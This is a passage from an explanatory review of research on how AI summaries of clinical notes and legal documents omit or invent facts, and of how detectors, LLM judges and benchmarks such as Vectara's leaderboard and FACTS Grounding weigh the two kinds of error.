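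The judges were close to chance at telling a note with an omission from the complete version, and they would be even less useful in a hospital, where there is only one version of each note. One typical judge scored each note out of 10 for accuracy and completeness and flagged those scoring 7 or below. It flagged 58.7% of notes with added or altered content but only 4.7% of notes with an omission, compared with 5.7% of complete notes.

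A Gemini judge with the same instructions did much better, though it still missed most omissions. It flagged 90.9% of the notes with added or altered content and 19.9% of those with an omission, but only 2.1% of the complete ones.

Some judges are instructed to ignore omissions. Fox and colleagues' company uses one in its own product whose instructions included the line "Omissions are NOT errors." Deleting the line didn't help, but telling the judge to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%. With that instruction, the judge also flagged 12.1% of the complete notes, too many for routine use.

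Fox and colleagues had most of these judges answer without extended reasoning, to match the usual limits on cost and time. When they let one judge reason at length, its score for distinguishing notes with an omission from complete versions of the same notes rose from 0.57 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Its score for added and altered content also rose, and a gap between the two scores remained.

### Two remedies and the case that defeats both

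Fox and colleagues found two methods that work better. Both replace the open question of whether anything is missing with a series of specific questions. In their pipeline, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step discards unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by importance. A judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

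The rule about critical facts caught more omissions than flagging notes that contain too small a share of the listed facts. Each list has about 38 facts, so one missing fact lowers the share by less than 3 percentage points. In a smaller test with the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, flagging by share caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

The other method is a single prompt produced by a program that improves prompts. It instructs the judge to list the facts in the transcript, check the note for each one, and then give a score out of 10. Any score below 10 counts as a flag. The prompt was useless until the judge had room to reason at length, because the judge couldn't follow the instructions without it.

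Fox and colleagues also tested both methods and their best ordinary judge on 261 real notes from commercial scribes. Earlier checks had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

| Method | Constructed notes with an omission | Constructed complete notes | Real notes with a confirmed omission | Real notes with no known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% flagged | 6.5% flagged | 29.9% flagged | 9.8% flagged |
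| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

On the constructed notes, both methods caught far more omissions than the ordinary judge but still missed most of them. They did better on critical omissions, of which the pipeline caught 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note and the pipeline 45 cents, but the pipeline identifies the missing fact, so the doctor doesn't have to reread the whole note.

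All three methods flagged many more of the real notes than of the constructed ones, including real notes with no known error. Some of those notes may have contained errors that earlier checks missed. The pipeline marked an average of two facts as missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the constructed set, so the real notes were probably less complete than the earlier checks had found. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the real notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others.

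Neither method reliably detects when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. For example, Mrs Hall's penicillin allergy might be missing from the allergy list but mentioned in the treatment plan as the reason she got doxycycline. A checker that looks for the allergy anywhere in the note will find it and won't flag the omission. The pipeline caught none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt caught four.

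It's debatable whether removing one mention of a fact and leaving another is an omission, since a careful reader could still find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 cases Fox and colleagues built, the remaining mention was under a different heading, and a doctor in a hurry might read only the list of allergies. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would at least detect that the fact is in the wrong place.

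Looking for missing facts can also make a checker worse at noticing invented ones, because an invented fact doesn't remove anything from the list. The pipeline flagged only 3 of 20 notes with added or altered content, a weakness the single prompt didn't have, so a hospital using the pipeline would need another checker for those errors.

Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially and designed the pipeline, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary judges fail. The doctor who agreed with the pipeline in all ten disputed cases was a co-author, but didn't know which method had given which answer. Fox and colleagues did publish their test notes, prompts and judgements. Fu and colleagues, who work at universities, also found the same asymmetry in a different task. The asymmetry is therefore more certain than the size of the pipeline's advantage.

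### Learning from past summaries what belongs in a new one

An omission checker needs a way to determine which facts matter. Fox and colleagues' pipeline uses a language model for this. Lin and colleagues reasoned that hospitals already have a record of what clinicians consider important, because clinicians have been writing summaries for decades. Their system, OmitEHR, learns from those summaries in four steps.

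1. GPT-5-mini compares each sentence in the notes from past hospital stays with the clinician's summary. It labels the sentence 2 if the summary states it directly, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly and 0 if the summary doesn't reflect it at all. A much smaller model then learns to predict which sentences will get a 1 or a 2.
2. When a new patient leaves hospital, the small model ranks the sentences in the patient's notes and keeps the top 100.
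3. A language model checks each of these 100 sentences against the new summary, using the same three labels.
4. OmitEHR flags the sentences that get a 0 as possible omissions.

In symbols, if $s$ is a sentence in the record, the set of possible omissions is

$$O=\{\,s\in\text{top 100}\;:\;\text{coverage}(s)=0\,\}$$

Clinicians often mention planned scans in their summaries and rarely include routine lines such as "All other systems reviewed and are negative," so the small model should rank Mrs Hall's X-ray highly. If the language model finds no mention of an X-ray in the new summary, OmitEHR flags the omission. The language model checks only 100 sentences however long the record is, so checking a summary costs 3 to 13 cents and takes less than 20 seconds.

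Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with a pipeline that uses GPT-5-mini to judge the importance of every sentence. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed each method's ten highest-ranked possible omissions per summary without knowing which method had produced them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of OmitEHR's ten and 3.32 of the other pipeline's. Both clinicians agreed on an average of 2.84 for OmitEHR and 0.68 for the other pipeline.

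In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. Important omissions were evidently still common in summaries by a strong 2025 model.

These results show that many of OmitEHR's flags are right, but not that it finds most omissions. It checks only the top 100 sentences, which on average contained just 52% of the sentences that the labels counted as belonging in the summary. Many of the others, though, probably repeat facts that are in the top 100. The clinicians also saw a language model's short explanation of each possible omission, which may have made them more likely to agree. Lin and colleagues included no sentences that clearly weren't omissions, so they can't tell how often the clinicians would have wrongly confirmed one.

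If clinicians have habitually left out something important, OmitEHR's small model will also learn to treat it as something that doesn't belong. This is a practical concern, because the San Francisco physicians averaged almost one omission per summary.

Another detector, MED-OMIT, as Lin and colleagues describe it, lists the facts from a doctor-patient conversation that are missing from the note and weights each one by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. This suits symptoms, but it could undervalue facts that matter mainly for treatment, such as Mrs Hall's penicillin allergy, which doesn't change how likely pneumonia is.

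*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) introduces EmbedKDECheck, a method with no separate measure of importance. It represents words as points in a mathematical space, with words of similar meaning close together, and looks for words in the report that are far from anything in the summary. If the report describes a hepatectomy (removal of part of the liver) without infection and the summary mentions only "surgery", the method picks out both "hepatectomy" and "infection". It runs on an ordinary computer, so hospitals don't have to send records to an outside company.

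EmbedKDECheck had an F1 score of 0.91 for detecting incomplete summaries of artificial French medical reports, compared with 0.80 for two methods that prompted GPT-4. But Oukelmoun and colleagues had created the incomplete summaries by removing about half of each report's sentences before GPT-4 summarized it. Such a large loss is much easier to detect than one missing allergy.

CARE has a language model score each source sentence for importance and for how likely it is to be missing from the summary. It highlights the sentence if both scores reach their thresholds. Bedi and colleagues set the two thresholds together, using documents with labelled omissions. If $O$ is the set of true omissions in a document and $F$ the set of highlighted sentences, they require that

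$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|O\setminus F|}{|O|}\right]\le 0.15$$

CARE should leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unhighlighted on average, and the method gives 95% confidence that the thresholds achieve this for similar documents. Setting the thresholds one at a time wouldn't give the same guarantee, because the second could remove highlights that were counted when the first was set. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels, which GPT-5 produced using a human-written summary as a guide.

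The guarantee also creates a lot of work for the reader. On one hospital's discharge summaries, CARE highlighted an average of 8 summary sentences as possible hallucinations and 236 source sentences, about two thirds of the record, as possible omissions. Someone who has to read that much might as well read the whole record. For doctor-patient conversations, which are shorter, it highlighted a more manageable 15 sentences.

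### How far experts differ on what is key

CARE's workload was high partly because so much of the source text was labeled as key. For those discharge summaries, 61% of the source sentences were labeled as omissions. A summary a tenth as long as its source could hardly have included the content of all those sentences, unless the source was very repetitive. Clinicians would probably have set a different standard for what counts as key, though they don't fully agree with each other.

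Reviewers agree well when a summary leaves out a lot. Two surgeons judged whether summaries were complete, in a sample that included Oukelmoun and colleagues' half-empty reports, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82 out of a possible 1. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians label 300 source sentences by whether the clinician's summary reflected them. They gave the same label only 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.647, even though they were judging just what the summary contained, not what it should have contained.

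The clinicians agreed less about which omissions matter. Of the 141 possible omissions from OmitEHR that at least one clinician confirmed, both confirmed 71. For the pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance, both confirmed 17 of 83. Requiring two clinicians to confirm each omission instead of one therefore reduces the count for the same summaries by about half or more. Hallucination counts can also change this way, but reviewers of a hallucination at least judge the same statement against the same source.

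The same person can also grade an omission differently on a second look. Fox and colleagues had a doctor grade ten facts that their pipeline had labelled critical and missing. At first the doctor graded only one as critical, though all ten seemed to matter clinically. After seeing the pipeline's reasoning, the doctor graded six as critical. In the same session, the doctor graded two days of heavy coughing as peripheral, the lowest grade, then changed it to critical after noticing that the patient also had signs of a blood clot in the calf, which could have travelled to the lungs.

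## What legal summaries show

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website, publishes court documents alongside summaries that legal experts spend one to four hours writing. Like hospital archives, it shows what experts consider key. Researchers have used it to test whether models also omit more than they add when they summarize legal cases.

Legal summaries probably show the same pattern as medical ones, but the evidence is much thinner. It consists of one large recent study of case summaries and several smaller or older ones, and none resembles the medical reviews in which doctors checked hundreds of notes against transcripts. Reiter mentions a legal company that worries most about omissions. Much of the concern about AI in law is about research tools that invent citations, which isn't an error in transforming an existing document.

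### Twenty-six items from a case file

In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had twelve models summarize 100 civil rights cases, 83 of them filed in 2025. The case files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. One contained 14 documents, together about as long as five novels. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and six smaller open-source models. The newest of the twelve dated from August 2025.

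The main score comes from a checklist of 26 items that experts designed for an earlier benchmark. The items include the filing date, the parties, the judge's name, court rulings, appeals and settlement terms. For each item, an LLM judge extracts the details from the model's summary and the expert's summary, then compares them.

| Expert's summary | Model's summary | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
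| Filed on 30 April 2025 | Filed on 30 April 2025 | Full credit |
| Filed on 30 April 2025 | Filed in April 2025 | Half credit |
| Filed on 30 April 2025 | Filed on 3 April 2025 | No credit, so precision and recall both fall |
| Gives the settlement terms | (nothing) | Recall falls |
| (nothing) | Mentions an appeal | Precision falls |

The checklist score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Experts also include facts that fit none of the 26 items, so Dou and colleagues score these separately and add a score for writing style. The overall score is

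$$S=0.9\,[(1-r)\,S_{\text{checklist}}+r\,S_{\text{other facts}}]+0.1\,S_{\text{style}}$$

where $r$ is the share of the expert's summary that the other facts take up, about 11% on average.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best checklist score, with a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates and 0.80 on judges' names. Its three lowest scores, 0.12, 0.11 and 0, were all on items about settlements. Only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so these low scores come from few examples. But settlements can be the most important part of a case, and they usually appear near the end of a long file.

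Gemini's recall fell from 63.6% on the shortest files to 47.9% on the longest, while its precision rose slightly. The experts' summaries grew from an average of 470 words for the shortest cases to 1,339 for the longest, but Gemini's grew only from 405 to 560. Draper and colleagues' AI scribes had the same problem, writing notes of about the same length whatever the visit.

Unlike most scribes, these models had a full list of what to include, because the checklist definitions were in their instructions. Not knowing what the reader wanted therefore can't explain most of the missing items. The models also found more of the information when Dou and colleagues had them go through each file in pieces and update a running checklist. Recall was 28 points higher on average than in the top five models' summaries, although a checklist can be as long as necessary. This method also collected more wrong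 entries, because a mistake made early in the file tended to stay on the list.

### Extra details that may be true

Ten of the twelve models had clearly higher precision than recall, so Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit key information more often than they hallucinate. They have good evidence of omissions, but they didn't measure hallucinations. Their method counts a detail as extra if the expert's summary doesn't contain it, even if the case file does.

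One example is the case of a Palestinian woman in immigration detention. The expert's summary stops at 1 July 2025, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both report an order the judge made on 16 July. The order is almost certainly in the file, since two models reported it independently, but mentioning it would probably lower the models' precision.

The gap between precision and recall also says less about hallucination than it seems to. If $m$ is the number of matching details, $n_{\text{model}}$ the number in the model's summary and $n_{\text{expert}}$ the number in the expert's, then

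$$\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}=\frac{m/n_{\text{model}}}{m/n_{\text{expert}}}=\frac{n_{\text{expert}}}{n_{\text{model}}}$$

Precision is therefore higher than recall whenever the model includes fewer details than the expert. Suppose the expert gives 50 details and the model gives 40, of which 30 match. Precision is 75% and recall is 60%, whether the model's other ten details are all true or all invented. (For averages over many cases, the formula is only approximate.)

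The two exceptions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, fit this explanation. Both had slightly higher recall than precision, which implies that they included slightly more checklist details than the experts did. GPT-5's summaries were also the longest, averaging 943 words. These scores do not show that GPT-5 hallucinates more than it omits.

By these scores, even the best model's summaries lacked or got wrong about 45% of the details in the experts' summaries. The true figure may be lower, because the model used as the judge also makes mistakes. When open-source models like the judge extracted checklists from summaries, they scored at most 69 out of 100 for agreement with people's checklists. Human annotators scored about 84 for agreement with each other.

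Dou and colleagues also measured how often Gemini gave too little or too much information on each item, but the paper gives two different pairs of medians. One is 76.5% for too little and 26.5% for too much, and the other is 70% and 59%. The median for too little is higher in both pairs, by 50 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second.

### Accepting a faulty summary

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests whether models accept faulty statements about Korean court cases, not whether they write them. In its summary task, a model reads a judgment and answers yes or no to a ready-made summary. The researchers created hallucinations by adding details such as invented case numbers in the usual format, and created omissions by removing legally essential parts of a correct summary. Three Korean attorneys checked the answers.

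Thirteen models each judged 55 summaries in the hallucination test and 55 in the omission test. On average, they were right 86.3% of the time in the first and 60.0% in the second. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 58.2% in either test, so the models did barely better than that on omissions.

One judgment concerned a mortgage that was void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to agree to it. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that gave this outcome but left out the evidence about the plaintiff's capacity and the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. A weaker model, A.X 3.1 Light, accepted a summary that said the Supreme Court had agreed with the lower court.

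A.X 3.1 Light answered yes to almost everything, so its results don't show a particular weakness with omissions. A tendency to answer yes doesn't explain the results for GPT-5.4, which did so only about half the time. Across all four of the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 0.933 in the hallucination tests and 0.533 in the omission tests. But the tasks include choosing relevant precedents, where an omission is a missing case rather than a missing fact.

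The researchers call omission the most prevalent risk, but they wrote the errors themselves, so the benchmark can't show how often models make them. It does suggest that judges of legal summaries have the same weakness Fox and colleagues found in judges of clinical notes.

The test may exaggerate the weakness. The models could write at most 64 tokens, which left little room for the kind of reasoning that helped Fox and colleagues' judges. The published sample prompts also ask whether a summary is accurate or appropriate, not whether it is complete, so a model could reasonably accept an accurate but incomplete summary.

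### Showing lawyers both errors

A lawyer checking a summary needs to see what is wrong and what is missing. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype designed to show both. A deposition is sworn testimony that a witness gives before trial, and its transcript can run to hundreds of pages.

The prototype first has a language model list the key facts in the transcript, with the page and line numbers for each. It then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. It also checks whether the lines that the summary cites support its claims. In one example, the summary says that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony mentions the $10 million but not life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. The lawyer then decides what to change in the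 summary.

Lawyers can also use the prototype to compare two summaries of the same deposition. It highlights the facts that appear in both and those that appear in only one, and lists facts missing from both. The list is useful because two summaries that agree may still omit the same fact.

Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine transcripts, averaging about 3,760 lines each. They report no error counts and no tests with lawyers, so the work can't show which error is more common or whether the tool helps. The list of facts could also become very long. The prototype doesn't yet let lawyers mark the vital facts, although they plan to add this. Without it, lawyers could face the same problem as readers of CARE, which highlighted about two thirds of some hospital records.

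### How few studies count both

None of these studies counts both additions and omissions against the source in the same summaries of legal documents. Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *CASESUMM*. They paid law students to read US Supreme Court opinions and compare five summaries of each, two by models and three by people. The students counted the false statements in each summary but only ranked the summaries from best to worst for completeness, so the number of omissions is unknown.

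The models were GPT-4 Turbo from 2023 and a small Mistral model that the researchers trained on the court's official summaries, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The students found ten factual errors in the Mistral model's summaries. One summary said that a trial court had found the Texas death penalty scheme unconstitutional, when the court had rejected every argument against it. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer and subtler errors. The students ranked its summaries at least as high for completeness as the official ones, which were more than twice as long.

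Earlier models often got basic facts wrong. In *Multi-LexSum* (2022), which used cases from the same clearinghouse as Dou and colleagues, experts reviewed long summaries by the model BART. It tended to invent key details such as the filing date or the name of the court, and the experts said correcting its summaries would take longer than writing new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect score on filing dates suggests such errors have become much rarer.

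Two recent studies count both additions and omissions, but neither has models summarize legal documents. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments. Annotators marked 4 of its 78 issues as absent from the judgment. On the 35 judgments used to measure recall, the model found about 60% of the issues one annotator listed and 76% of those the other listed. Omissions were clearly more common than additions by either annotator's list, but the number of omissions depended heavily on which list was used.

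*Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) found the opposite. About 36% of the summaries omitted at least one relevant event, and 45% contained a hallucination. This is weak evidence about documents, because the model had to interpret videos, and it could misinterpret a scene more easily than it could misread a written judgment.

### Additions that experts make on purpose

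Even a reliable count of additions would need careful interpretation, because legal experts often include information in their summaries that isn't in the source. In *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025) give the example of an EU regulation from March 2019 about the documents that companies publish when they sell securities. The expert's summary mentions a 2020 regulation that amended it. The original couldn't have mentioned the amendment, but a lawyer who didn't know about it might rely on outdated rules.

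Bendahman and colleagues looked for references to laws and for the names of organizations, places and people in two collections of expert summaries, one of EU legal acts and one of French legal documents for local authorities. In both collections, roughly two thirds of these references and names did not appear in the document being summarized.

These additions can lower the experts' scores on measures of faithfulness. On one automatic measure of consistency with the source, the experts' EU summaries averaged 0.20, while summaries by the models that Bendahman and colleagues trained averaged up to 0.39. The experts' summaries scored lower because they contained more content that the measure couldn't match to the source, not because they were less accurate.

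Bendahman and colleagues tried to teach models to make useful additions by giving them lists of names from related documents. In the EU collection, the best version included 30% of the outside names that the experts used and that appeared elsewhere in the collection, up from 19% with ordinary training. But those names made up only 8% of the names in its summaries.

The models also made errors that would matter a great deal to a lawyer. One summary cited Regulation 2017/1939 instead of 2017/1938, a mistake that can lead the reader to a different law. The models were older and no human experts evaluated the summaries, so the results don't show how well current models would do.

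A safer approach would be to give the model a list of amendments along with the regulation and count both as the source. A checker could then verify the useful additions, and the model wouldn't have to rely on memory.

### Omissions that favour one side

Which omissions count as errors also depends on who the summary is for. A defence lawyer preparing an argument may reasonably want a summary that focuses on facts that help the client, but a judge needs the facts that help either side. Leaving out a fact that helps the client's opponent could therefore be acceptable in the lawyer's summary and a serious omission in the judge's.

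Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested how an assigned legal role affects a model's summaries. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarized 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them criminal and half private law cases. For each criminal case, a model wrote one summary as a judge, one as a prosecutor, one as a defence lawyer and one with no role. In private law cases, lawyers for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and defence lawyer. Other models then extracted the facts from each decision and checked which of those facts each summary included.

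Summaries written for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes included fewer facts than those written for judges or with no role specified. Lack of space doesn't explain the difference, since o1's defence summaries of criminal cases averaged 670 words, about twice as many as its summaries with no role. The instructions told the defence lawyer to argue for the client and rebut the other side, so much of the extra length was probably argument.

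To measure whether the selection favoured one side, Cho and colleagues calculated

$$\text{favourability}=\frac{\text{favourable facts included}}{\text{all favourable facts}}-\frac{\text{unfavourable facts included}}{\text{all unfavourable facts}}$$

If a decision contains ten facts that help the defendant and ten that hurt, a summary with eight of the helpful facts and five of the harmful ones scores 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. A summary with five of each scores 0 because it leaves out as many helpful facts as harmful ones.

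The measured differences were small. The defence summaries favoured the defendant by 1.2 percentage points with one model as the classifier and by 4.1 with another. The summaries with no role favoured the defendant slightly more, by 4.7 and 4.8 points. The results also varied by several points between combinations of models, so they don't show that asking for a defence summary made the selection of facts more favourable to the defendant.

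Human reviewers found a much larger difference. Three annotators with Swiss legal training reviewed summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with less than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to come only from which facts the summaries left out. Emphasis and argument probably matter more, and checking only whether each fact appears in the summary would miss both.

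## How benchmarks weigh the two errors

A benchmark has to turn additions, distortions and omissions into a score, and some of the best-known benchmarks give omissions little or no weight. The ranking of two summaries can therefore change with the scoring rule, even when everyone agrees on what is wrong with each.

### A one-line summary against a complete one with an error

Suppose two models summarize the note about Mrs Hall, and a doctor considers all six of its facts key. Summary A includes only the fact that she came in with pneumonia. Summary B includes all six facts but adds that she smokes, which isn't in the note.

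| Summary | Claims | Supported claims | Key facts covered | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Precision ranks A first, although hardly any doctor would prefer A. F1 ranks B first by a wide margin because it is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so it is low whenever either is low.

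F1 gives precision and coverage equal weight. The general version, F-beta, lets the user choose the weights. If $P$ is precision and $C$ is coverage, then

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2P+C}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 favours coverage, a $\beta$ below 1 favours precision, and a $\beta$ of 1 gives F1. The effect is easier to see in terms of individual errors. Suppose that each supported claim covers exactly one key fact, and that a summary has $k$ correct facts, $a$ additions and $o$ omissions. Then $P=k/(k+a)$ and $C=k/(k+o)$, and the formula becomes

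$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,k}{(1+\beta^2)\,k+a+\beta^2o}$$

One omission therefore counts $\beta^2$ times as much as one addition. A distortion counts as both.

The ranking depends on the weighted errors per correct fact, $(a+\beta^2o)/k$. This is $5\beta^2$ for A (five omissions, one correct fact) and 1/6 for B (one addition, six correct facts). A ranks above B only if $\beta^2$ is below 1/30, or $\beta$ is below about 0.18, so someone who prefers A must think that one addition is worse than 30 omissions. If precision alone is used, $\beta$ is 0 and no number of omissions can outweigh an addition.

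### Scores that count only hallucinations

The best-known leaderboard of this kind belongs to Vectara, a company that sells tools for building AI systems on business documents. In the current version, from late 2025, each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated.

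$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{summaries scoring below 0.5}}{\text{articles the model summarized}}$$

The instructions call for a concise summary that uses only information from the passage, contains no inferences and is no longer than 20% of the original. They set no minimum length and don't specify which facts to include. A model may also decline to summarize a text that is unreadable or has too little content.

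At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Larger models that reason before answering did worse. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The ban on inference may partly explain this, since a model that reasons more could state a sensible conclusion that isn't in the passage. Rates were also higher for longer and more complex articles.

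Vectara reports two other figures alongside the hallucination rate. One is the answer rate, the share of articles the model agreed to summarize. It matters because refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate. For example, a model that would hallucinate on 50 of 100 difficult articles and 50 of 900 easy ones has a hallucination rate of 10% if it summarizes them all. If it refuses all the difficult articles, its hallucination rate falls to 50/900, or 5.6%, but its answer rate falls to 90%. The launch rankings would have excluded it, because they included only models with an answer rate of at least 95%. If it refused only half the difficult articles, it would have qualified, with an answer rate of 95% and a hallucination rate of 7.9%.

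The answer rate doesn't measure how much information a summary contains. A model that wrote one vague, true sentence about each article would have a 100% answer rate and no hallucinations. The average summary length would reveal this, but it doesn't affect the ranking, and it can't show whether a summary of normal length contains the right facts.

Like other counts of hallucinations per document, this rate favours shorter summaries. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, a summary with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, compared with 10% for a summary with five. A developer could therefore nearly halve the rate by halving the number of claims. The length cap doesn't prevent this, because it only stops summaries from being too long.

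### Different kinds of unsupported content

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination more carefully. The team, most of whom worked at Vectara, took summaries from an earlier version of the company's leaderboard, choosing passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed. Human annotators marked every suspicious phrase and gave it one of three labels.

A "benign" hallucination isn't in the passage, but common knowledge or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept it. People could reasonably disagree about a "questionable" one. An "unwanted" one contradicts the passage, or is neither in it nor true. Explaining that warfarin is a blood thinner would probably be benign, while inventing Mrs Hall's smoking would be unwanted. A summary with no marked phrases is "consistent".

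A summary gets the worst label given to any of its phrases. One unwanted phrase therefore counts against it as much as five, and a summary that omits everything important can still be labeled consistent.

The ranking of models depends on which labels count. GPT-4o had the fewest summaries with an unwanted hallucination, at 39%. When questionable and benign hallucinations also counted, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the fewest affected summaries, at 62%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fourth to joint seventh out of ten, because many of its summaries had nothing worse than a benign addition. These models are now old, and the percentages are high because the passages were chosen to be difficult. Still, the results show that even a score that doesn't measure coverage depends on deciding which additions are bad.

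The test also shows how much a leaderboard depends on its detector's accuracy. On these difficult summaries, the version of HHEM that Bao and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best detector, a version of GPT-4, reached 58%. Detectors do better on ordinary summaries, where errors are easier to spot, but small differences between models on an automatic leaderboard may still partly reflect the detector's mistakes.

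### Adding a minimum test of usefulness

A benchmark can also give no credit for answers that say too little. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark with 1,719 requests, each attached to a document. Some ask for summaries or rewrites, and others are questions that need long answers. LLM judges make two yes-or-no decisions about each response.

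1. Does the document or the request support every claim that needs support? A single unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate.
2. Does the response sufficiently address the request? If not, it is ineligible and counts as inaccurate too.

A response scores $g\times e$, where $g$ is 1 if the response is fully supported and $e$ is 1 if it is eligible. The benchmark averages these scores over responses and judges.

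Jacovi and colleagues added the second decision because a model could otherwise score well by giving evasive answers. In one of their examples, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This response is true but gives no reasons, so it is ineligible.

Summary A of Mrs Hall's note would probably fail this test, but Summary B would fail too, because the claim about smoking makes $g$ equal to 0. If the judges pass A, it ranks above B, and if they don't, the two summaries tie at 0. Under this rule, B can never rank above A, however little A contains.

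The usefulness test is also fairly lenient. In the original version, a response was ineligible only if all three judges agreed that it was. On a test set with known answers, each judge seems to have missed 63% to 81% of the ineligible responses, so requiring agreement would have let even more through. Jacovi and colleagues say they wanted to remove the worst responses and keep the focus on whether claims had support. A response that gave two of four reasons for the fall in revenue would probably pass, with no penalty for the missing two.

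The current version has the same requests but new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and o3 scored 36.2%.

The rule is very strict about additions and distortions, since one is enough to fail a long and otherwise excellent response. A score of 74.2% therefore means that about a quarter of responses failed, though much less than a quarter of the content may be wrong. If each response made 20 claims and each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 74% of responses would have no errors.

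The judges are far from perfect here too. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which were fully supported. The Gemini judge agreed with people 76% of the time and the GPT-5 judge 72%. A judge that called every response supported would have agreed more often than either, but it would never have caught an error. The researchers reasonably chose judges by a measure that weights supported and unsupported responses equally, but the published percentages are still only rough estimates.

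### Keeping the scores separate

The *FineSurE* framework of Song and colleagues reports three separate scores: faithfulness (the share of sentences without a factual error), completeness (its name for coverage) and conciseness (the share of sentences that convey a key fact).

If each claim about Mrs Hall is a separate sentence, Summary A scores 100% for faithfulness, 17% for completeness and 100% for conciseness. Summary B scores 86%, 100% and 86% on the same measures. The fault in each summary is easy to see, but a hospital could reasonably insist on high completeness, while a newsreader might care more about conciseness.

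Song and colleagues also sort factual errors into seven types. One type, "out of context", covers content from outside the source, which is an addition. The other six, such as a wrong name, a wrong verb, or a wrong time or place, are roughly distortions. Their framework can therefore report additions, distortions and omissions separately, which few benchmarks do. *UniSumEval* and *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* later used the same three scores on a wider range of texts.

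Separate scores don't rank two summaries when one is more faithful and the other more complete. A simple average does, but it gives additions extra weight. The sentence about smoking lowers B's faithfulness because it is unsupported and B's conciseness because it conveys no key fact, while an omission lowers only completeness. B still has the higher average, 0.90 to 0.72, but the double penalty could change the result of a closer comparison.

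### Lists of key facts

In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method, which scores a summary against a list of facts drawn from several human summaries of the same text. Annotators identify the facts in these human summaries and give each fact a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it. People rarely choose exactly the same facts, and the method uses these differences to measure each fact's importance instead of requiring a yes-or-no decision about whether it is key.

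Suppose four doctors summarize Mrs Hall's note. All four mention the pneumonia and the doxycycline, three mention the allergy, two the warfarin, two the X-ray and one the absence of chest pain. The weights are 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1.

The original score divides the total weight of the facts in a summary by the highest total possible for the same number of facts. Summary A has one fact with a weight of 4, and no single fact has a higher weight, so it scores 4/4, or 1. This early measure was meant for summaries of similar length, and when lengths differ, it can give a nearly empty summary a perfect score.

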